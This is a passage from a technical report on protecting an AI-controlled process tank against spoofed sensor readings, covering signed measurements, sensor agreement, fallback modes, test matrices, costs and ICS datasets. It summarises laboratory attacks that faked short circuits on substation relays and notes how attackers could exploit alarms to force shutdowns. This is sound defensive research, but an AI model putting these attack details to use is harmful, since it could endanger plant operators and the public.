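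Discarding a sensor works best when three are available, because the remaining two can still check each other. With only two sensors, the controller may not be able to identify which one to discard.

Holding the last sensor reading is safe only if the controller also holds the valve position. Otherwise, the stored reading has the same effect as a frozen sensor.

**An estimate** stays usable longer because it accounts for the flows in and out. Flow-meter errors can shift the tank's estimated level by up to 18 cm an hour, which gives the 33 minutes in the table. Mortlock and Al Faruque (2024), in *Adaptive Data Fusion for State Estimation and Control of Power Grids*, use neural networks to identify suspicious sensors and then choose among several models to estimate the grid's state. They tested this on standard model grids, so the results are indirect evidence for process plants.

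**A simple conventional controller** can run for days on one trusted sensor, with fixed limits on how far it may move the valves. It should ignore the suspect reading. This option isn't available at Yokkaichi, where conventional automation had failed, so the natural fallback there is manual control. Given the AI's 40% saving, manual control would use about two-thirds more steam than the AI.

When the controller hands over control, operators need to know which readings they can trust and what the controller was doing. If they have only a minute left to act, the handover mostly shifts the blame to them, so the software should either alert them earlier or go straight to shutdown.

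**A shutdown** has no standard price, because plants differ so much in output and restart time. The owner can estimate the cost of a spurious trip from earlier shutdowns:

cost = hours until normal production × loss per hour + spoiled product + restart costs

For example, a plant that loses $20,000 an hour and takes 24 hours to recover from a trip would lose $480,000, before counting spoiled product and restart costs. One spurious trip a month would cost almost $5.8 million a year, so the 5.5 cm threshold would be much cheaper than a lower one that causes more trips.

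The controller should skip any response it cannot complete in time. It should move back up the list of responses only after the readings have agreed for a set period and someone has investigated the alarm. Without that delay, an attacker could make the plant switch back and forth between controllers.

### Estimating which sensor is false

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) describes a method that keeps a running probability that each sensor is under attack, instead of using a fixed rule to trust or discard it. The method starts with a map of which sensors contribute to which estimated quantities. When a detector raises an alert about one quantity, the sensors that contribute to it become more suspect, and alerts about other quantities help narrow down which ones are under attack.

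Bayes' rule determines how far each alert changes the probability. In simplified form, for a single sensor:

new odds = old odds × (chance of an alert during an attack / chance of a false alert)

In the experiments, the detector was assumed to miss 30% of attacks, and its false-alarm rate was kept below 5%. Each alert therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by at least 70/5 = 14. If the initial probability of an attack is 1%, one alert raises it to 12%, a second to 66% and a third to 97%. If it is one in a million, six alerts raise it to 88%. This calculation treats the alerts as independent. However, one lasting disturbance can cause a series of alerts, so Andersson and Dán's model also takes the previous alert into account.

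When the method cannot determine whether a sensor is reliable, it can probe the system. It calculates one state estimate with the sensor and one without it, then chooses a control command that is safe under both estimates and should make their predictions differ as much as possible. The next readings show which prediction was more accurate.

The test system was a simulated cart balancing a pole, with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. In the longer attacks, the pole fell in every run with each of the five comparison methods, but much less often with the new method. One comparison method ignored all the sensors after an alert and relied on predictions, and it failed even though it received a signal when the attack ended. The new method kept using the sensors it still rated as trustworthy. Probing improved the results further, particularly when the attack moved from one sensor to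 another.

The results support discarding a false sensor before falling back on an estimate, at least when an attack lasts a long time relative to how fast the process changes. A pole falls within seconds, but the tank's estimate stays useful for half an hour. Probing also requires a system that responds differently in different states. In a tank with straight walls, ten extra litres raise the level by the same amount whether it starts at 2 m or 3 m, so this kind of probe could not distinguish the two levels, though it might in a tank with sloping walls.

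### What CISA and its partners ask for

In December 2025, CISA and agencies from several countries published joint guidance on AI in industrial control generally, not only on spoofing. Three of its themes apply here.

It asks operators to control where their training data is stored and who can change it, and to extend their data-integrity programme to the AI. They should also log the AI's inputs and outputs. For sensor readings, a useful log would record whether each signature was valid and whether the sensors agreed, so that engineers can exclude doubtful data before retraining.

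The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop. Where AI does change the control logic, safety thresholds or alternative sensors should give people points at which to intervene. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Having an operator approve every valve movement would be impractical in a fast process, but a disagreement between sensors is a sensible point to ask for a decision if there is time. Operators also need regular practice in manual control because people lose skills they don't use.

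Under the guidance, operators should also compare expected false positives with the base rate of true positives. In its example of a maintenance system, false alarms must be rare and come with enough context to act on. The guidance doesn't define "rare", so each plant has to decide what it means and calculate thresholds accordingly.

AI-controlled processes should be able to fall back to conventional automation or manual control. The plant should set the thresholds for this switch in advance and include AI failures in its safety and incident-response procedures. The agencies add that large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in industrial control.

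### How attackers could use the alarms

Requiring sensors to agree makes it harder for an attacker to manipulate a plant but can make it easier to shut the plant down. An attacker must falsify several readings consistently to change the tank's level unnoticed, whereas one crude false reading is enough to make the sensors disagree. If every disagreement leads to a shutdown, the attacker can cause a costly spurious trip without understanding the process. A stream of messages with invalid MACs could have the same effect if the controller shuts the plant down when it rejects messages.

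Repeated alarms can also make a second attack easier, because managers may raise the threshold or switch the check off after several unexplained shutdowns. An attacker might even want the plant to switch to its simple fallback controller, for example because that controller depends on a sensor that is easier to falsify.

The best protection is to require more evidence for more disruptive responses. When one reading is disputed, the controller should normally discard a sensor or use an estimate. The plant should shut down when time is running out, when no trusted measurement remains, or when the safety instrumented system detects a dangerous condition with its own sensors. The agreement check should not be able to block or delay a shutdown triggered by the safety instrumented system.

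Some processes need a different final step. If the tank supplies cooling water to a reactor, closing the tank's inlet could eventually leave the reactor without cooling. The plant then has to reduce the reactor's output first, or keep a separate water supply, so that a false alarm about the tank cannot create a worse danger elsewhere.

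## Testing the combined defence and adding up its cost

The work is finished when the plant's owner knows how far each type of attacker can push the tank's level without triggering an alarm, and that the process can tolerate that much change. A recent substation experiment shows what a well-informed attacker can do when a plant has neither signed measurements nor an independent check.

### Coordinated false data in a substation

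*Resilience of IEC 61850 Sampled Values-Based Protection Systems* (Mishchenko, Oleinikova and Erdődi, 2026) reports laboratory attacks on real protection equipment. An amplifier reproduced the simulated currents and voltages of a power line. A Siemens device digitised them and published 4,000 frames a second, which a Siemens protection relay read. The relay sent its trip signal back to the amplifier by wire. The attacker had access to the network between the two Siemens devices, and the paper describes no message authentication.

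The relay used distance protection, which detects a nearby short circuit by dividing voltage by current and checking whether the ratio is very small. To fake a short circuit, the attacker had to change both quantities consistently. In normal operation the relay received about 83 volts and 0.37 amperes (scaled down from the line's real values), a ratio of roughly 224 ohms. The false frames gave about 5 volts and 22 amperes, or 0.23 ohms, and the relay tripped.

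The table summarises the four attacks. Its last column is an inference, since the experiment did not include a MAC.

| Attack | What the relay did | Did the relay raise an alarm? | Likely effect of a MAC on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faked a short circuit | Tripped a healthy line | No | The relay rejects the false frames |
| Hid a real short circuit behind recorded normal values | Nothing | No | The relay rejects the old frames if the MAC covers a counter that never repeats, but it has no valid measurements |
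| Added a conflicting stream of measurements | Blocked its own protection | Yes | The relay ignores the false stream and keeps working |
| Disrupted the time signal | Blocked its own protection | Yes | None |

The relay logged alarms during both attacks that blocked protection, although the paper concludes that such attacks can do this without raising alarms. The two attacks that stayed hidden are more worrying. A MAC would expose the attempt to hide a short circuit, but the line would remain unprotected until the relay got measurements from another source.

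Mishchenko and colleagues therefore recommend trusted independent channels. A separate wire would carry an on-off confirmation from the digitising device to the relay, and the relay at the far end of the line would send its own signal over another path. They expect the wire to add less than a millisecond of delay and the far-end signal a few milliseconds, but they have not tested this design. Both proposed ways to trip need the confirmation from the local digitising device, so a cut wire or a compromised device could stop both from working.

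The attacks were coordinated in that they kept voltage and current consistent, but the attacker needed only one position on the network because both measurements travelled in one stream. A plant that sends its pressure, radar and flow readings through one unauthenticated switch has the same problem.

*An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* describes a similar result on other equipment. False measurements made a relay calculate a current of more than 14,000 amperes on a line carrying about 223, which triggered the relay's overcurrent protection. The testbed's intrusion detector reported a replayed command within half a millisecond, but it cannot detect spoofing that follows the protocol's rules. Conversely, Cibin and colleagues point out that checks based on physics can miss a replay of normal readings, because those readings are physically consistent.

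### What signing and agreement add to each other

Without signatures, an attacker on the network can change every reading at once so that they all agree. If each instrument signs with its own key, the attacker has to compromise each one separately. Signing therefore restores the independence that an agreement rule needs.

It also shows the controller which readings to discard. Suppose the controller has N independent values for the tank's level, and an attacker on the network falsifies s of them. To recover the true level, it needs

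without signing: N ≥ 2s + 1

with signing: N ≥ s + 1

With signing, the controller can reject values that fail their signature checks, so it needs only one genuine value. It can then tolerate two false values out of three instead of one. This works only for values changed after signing, and the controller has no other value to compare with the last one. An attacker could corrupt two signed messages and spoof the third sensor with a physical signal. The controller should therefore raise an alarm when it loses two values, even though the third has a valid signature.

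Sharing one key among the instruments removes most of this gain. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of extracting the key from each instrument. The attacker must forge readings from two of the three instruments to outvote the third.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker can forge enough readings |
|---|---|
| One instrument | 10% |
| Three instruments with separate keys | 2.8% |
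| Three instruments with one shared key | 27.1% |
| Three instruments behind one signing gateway, with a 10% chance of compromise | 10% |

Three instruments that share a key are less secure than one, because an attacker can steal the key from any of them. If one gateway signs for all three, or one laptop or maintenance account can replace all their keys, the risk returns to that of a single instrument. The 10% is only an illustration, but a shared key is worse than separate keys whatever the exact figure.

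Agreement among independent sensors covers problems that signing cannot, such as physical interference, a miscalibrated sensor or an instrument whose key has been stolen. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) takes a similar approach for groups of sensing devices, using cryptographic keys to exclude outsiders and other checks to deal with insiders.

### Signing only some of the readings

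Instruments with slow processors may not be able to sign every measurement. *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lesi, Jovanov and Pajic, 2018) reports timings from a 96-megahertz processor of the kind used in cars. A simple control calculation took about 5 microseconds, while computing a 128-bit MAC for one measurement took about 100 microseconds.

Signing only occasional readings can still limit an attacker if the controller also runs a residual test. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jovanov and Pajic, 2017) proves that, for linear systems, suitable intermittent authentication either keeps the error in the estimated state within a fixed limit or exposes the attack. Even an attacker who knows the schedule in advance must leave the authenticated readings unchanged to stay hidden. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation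 with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) studies how often readings must be authenticated to prevent hidden attacks from increasing the error without limit.

In the tank, an attacker who stayed within the CUSUM limit could shift the estimated level by about 1.4 mm a second. If one reading a minute were signed, the estimate would be 8.4 cm wrong when the next signed reading arrived, which exceeds the single-reading threshold of 5.5 cm. The attacker would therefore have to bring the estimate back before each signed reading, so the error could not go much beyond 10 cm.

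Another way to save money is to protect a few sensors well and use them to support the rest, as *Secure Fusion Estimation Against FDI Sensor Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) proposes. This doesn't work with a simple majority vote, because if only the radar gauge signs its readings, an attacker on the network can falsify the pressure and flow readings together and outvote it. When a signed sensor disagrees with two unsigned ones, the controller should raise an alarm and not discard the signed sensor's reading.

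### A test matrix for the tank

The example design tested here has a pressure transmitter and a radar gauge, which each measure the level to within 3 cm, and two flow meters, which supply the flow balance. The controller uses the average of the two level readings as long as they differ by no more than 6 cm. If they differ by more than 6 cm twice in a row, it raises an alarm and uses the flow balance to decide which reading to discard. The flow balance restarts every hour from the level on which both level sensors agree. "Signing alone" means a single pressure transmitter that signs its readings.

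Each cell gives the largest lasting error that should cause no alarm, then the expected time to detect a sudden false jump of one metre. Where an attacker can hide any error, the tank fills until the float switch acts at 4.5 m, 1.5 m above the target.

| Attacker | Signing alone | Agreement alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacker | Under 1 cm; 1–2 s | 1.5 m; never | Under 1 cm; 1–2 s |
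| Malware in one level instrument, without its key | None; 1 s | 6 cm; 2 s | None; 1 s |
| Malware in one level instrument, with its key | 1.5 m; never | 6 cm; 2 s | 6 cm; 2 s |
| Malware in the controller | 1.5 m; never | 1.5 m; never | 10 cm; 50 s, with a separate monitor |
| Nearby attacker, one level sensor | 1.5 m; never | 6 cm; 2 s | 6 cm; 2 s |
| Coordinated physical attack on both level sensors | 1.5 m; never | Up to 18 cm more each hour; 2 s | Up to 18 cm more each hour; 2 s |
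| Coordinated physical attack on level and flow sensors | 1.5 m; never | 1.5 m; never | 1.5 m; never |
| *False alarms a month, no attack* | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| *Added delay per cycle, no attack* | 7 µs | 30 µs | 51 µs |

The network attacker's remaining centimetre comes from late messages. If the controller accepts readings up to two seconds old, the level may have changed by 4 mm since the measurement. The matrix result for malware in the controller is based on the assumption that a separate monitor receives the signed readings and raises an alarm when the level is 10 cm from the target. At the fastest rise, the alarm comes after 50 seconds, and staff then have about 12 minutes before the water reaches the float switch.

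These are predictions, and a worse result in a test would probably mean that two sensors share something the engineers missed.

### Running the tests fairly

A high detection rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop real attacks, because an attacker who knows the thresholds can stay within them, as Ahmed and Zhou point out. Testers should therefore know the thresholds too. They can add a small error to a sensor's readings and increase it until the alarm sounds, once in sudden steps and once slowly over several hours. An independent measurement, such as a dipstick reading, gives the true level.

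Testers can imitate a nearby attacker without aiming radio waves at a working plant. They can apply a known false pressure with ordinary calibration equipment, or use test firmware to add an offset before the reading is signed. Both methods test the response to a false reading, but only a separate laboratory test can show how easily interference produces one.

Testers should repeat the tests while the tank is filling, when its surface is still, and when one sensor is away for calibration. They should also combine attacks, for example by blocking the radar gauge's messages while spoofing the pressure sensor.

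False alarms take longer to measure. If alarms occur at random at an average rate of λ a month, the chance of seeing none in T months is

e^(−λT)

If false alarms average one a month, the chance of seeing none in three months is about 5%. Three months without a false alarm are therefore good evidence that the rate is below one a month. If there is one false alarm, the test has to last about 4.7 months to provide equally good evidence.

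Tests of learned detectors should compare attack and normal periods from the same recording, as Ozbek and colleagues did for ProvICS, and should use only earlier data to train the detector and set its threshold. The researchers measured the effect of this comparison using AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random attack period as more suspicious than a random normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a synthetic test, they kept the evidence of an attack the same but made the normal and attack recordings increasingly different. AUC rose from 0.760 to 0.983 when they compared separate recordings but stayed at about 0.760 within one recording. On real testbed data, the AUCs from the two methods differed by up to 0.54.

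They also count each alarm toward only one attack. Otherwise, a detector that raised a single day-long alarm would get credit for every attack that day.

### The tank's complete budget

No figure in this budget comes from measurements of a process tank with this design. Researchers measured or estimated the "comparable" figures on other equipment, the "calculated" figures follow from the tank's stated design, and the plant would have to measure the "assumed" figures.

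| Item | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 1 pressure transmitter, 1 radar gauge, 2 flow meters | Assumed design |
| Signing hardware | 4 circuits next to the converters, each with its own keys | Assumed design |
| Other new hardware | 1 separate monitor, 1 isolated power supply, 1 separate network route | Assumed design |
| Extra power | About 250 mW per instrument, 1 W in total | Comparable: software estimate for SensorGuard-RV |
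| Reading the sensor and sealing the value | 52 µs, in all instruments at once | Comparable: SensorGuard-RV's accelerometer |
| Sending four packets on a 100-megabit network | 29 µs | Calculated |
| Checking four MACs | 16 µs | Comparable: single-board computer in substation research |
| Applying the agreement rule | 10 µs | Assumed |
| **Total time per cycle** | **107 µs** | Sum |
| Data per reading | 24 bytes instead of 4 | Calculated |
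| False alarms from disagreeing sensors | 1 a month | Assumed |
| False alarms from key or clock errors | 0.1 a month | Assumed |

The total is about 107 microseconds, or 0.01% of the one-second control cycle. A single unsigned transmitter would need about 56 microseconds for reading and sending, so the two defences add about 51 microseconds. If the instruments had to compute their MACs in software at the speed Lesi and colleagues measured, two tags would take about 200 microseconds, which is still negligible in a one-second cycle.

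Each packet contains a 4-byte reading, a 4-byte counter and two 8-byte tags, one for the controller and one for the monitor. The counter and tags add 20 bytes per reading, which hardly matters on a modern network. On a serial line at 9,600 bits a second, the four instruments' counters and tags would take 83 milliseconds to send, which also fits within the cycle.

The false-alarm figure is the least certain. If each level sensor's random error is typically 1 cm, the two readings will differ by more than 6 cm about 59 times a month. Two such differences in a row would occur only about once in 60 years if successive errors are unrelated. In practice, most false alarms will come from foam, splashing and maintenance, so the budget assumes one false alarm a month until the plant has its own records.

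Power is a bigger obstacle than computing time, since the signing instruments would need a separate supply or a more efficient chip. The instruments also have no reliable price, because the published designs are prototypes for other kinds of sensor.

Several attacks remain possible after all this spending:

- A nearby attacker can shift the controlled level by up to 6 cm.
- Someone who can spoof both level sensors can move it by up to 18 cm an hour.
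- Someone who can also falsify the flow readings can fill the tank to the float switch.
- A network attacker can block messages and force the plant into its fallback mode.

For a water tank, the 6 cm error hardly matters, and the float switch limits larger errors. The plant could reasonably leave out the signing circuits next to the converters and have the input cards sign the measurements instead, which would avoid most of the new hardware. The full design makes more sense for a vessel in which a metre of error could cause an explosion or a toxic release.

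### Testbeds and datasets

*A Roadmap to Available ICS Datasets and Testbeds for Cybersecurity Research* (Alqahtani and Hammoudeh, 2026) compares 28 datasets and 24 testbeds for industrial control systems and finds no standard way of evaluating defences. Each study tends to choose its own data, attacks and measures, so results are hard to compare. The table lists some of the most relevant options. The sizes of SWaT and WADI come from *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026).

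| Name | Process | Best use here | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT | Working six-stage water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators | Comparing level, flow and pressure readings | Small, and only one type of process |
| WADI | Working water distribution network with 127 channels | Attacks whose effects spread between stages | Slow process |
| HAI | Real hardware connected to simulated power generation, with boiler, turbine and water treatment | Faster and more varied processes | Partly simulated |
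| BATADAL | Simulated water distribution | Cheap first comparison of detectors | No real sensors |
| Virtual Tennessee-Eastman Testbed | Simulated chemical plant with real or virtual controllers | Testing a controller's response | Not publicly available |
| ProvICS | Simulated chemical reactor with a real controller | Combining process and computer data | All process values pass through one controller |
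| *FDI attacks on Sampled Values* | Simulated substation with 148 attack scenarios | Altered and added messages | Not a process plant |

Users should check a dataset's contents before relying on a summary. Alqahtani and Hammoudeh's text describes EPIC, a power-system dataset, as covering normal operation, but their comparison table lists false-data and replay attacks for it.

Researchers can test an agreement rule on recorded data, and they can imitate signatures by marking as rejected every reading that a network attacker changed. Testing a learned controller properly requires a simulator or a working plant that responds to it, because if the controller chose a different valve position from the one in a recording, the later recorded readings would no longer be correct.

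No published test appears to combine signed sensors, several modalities and a learned controller. The survey's comparison tables don't record whether any sensor signs its readings. Experiments at SWaT authenticated messages between controllers, SensorGuard-RV signed one sensor's readings, and the learned controller at Yokkaichi ran a real column but has no reported spoofing tests. A simulated chemical plant would be a sensible place to combine them, because a failed test there damages nothing. Researchers could feed the learned controller every combination of errors that the agreement rule accepts, then repeat the worst cases with real instruments.
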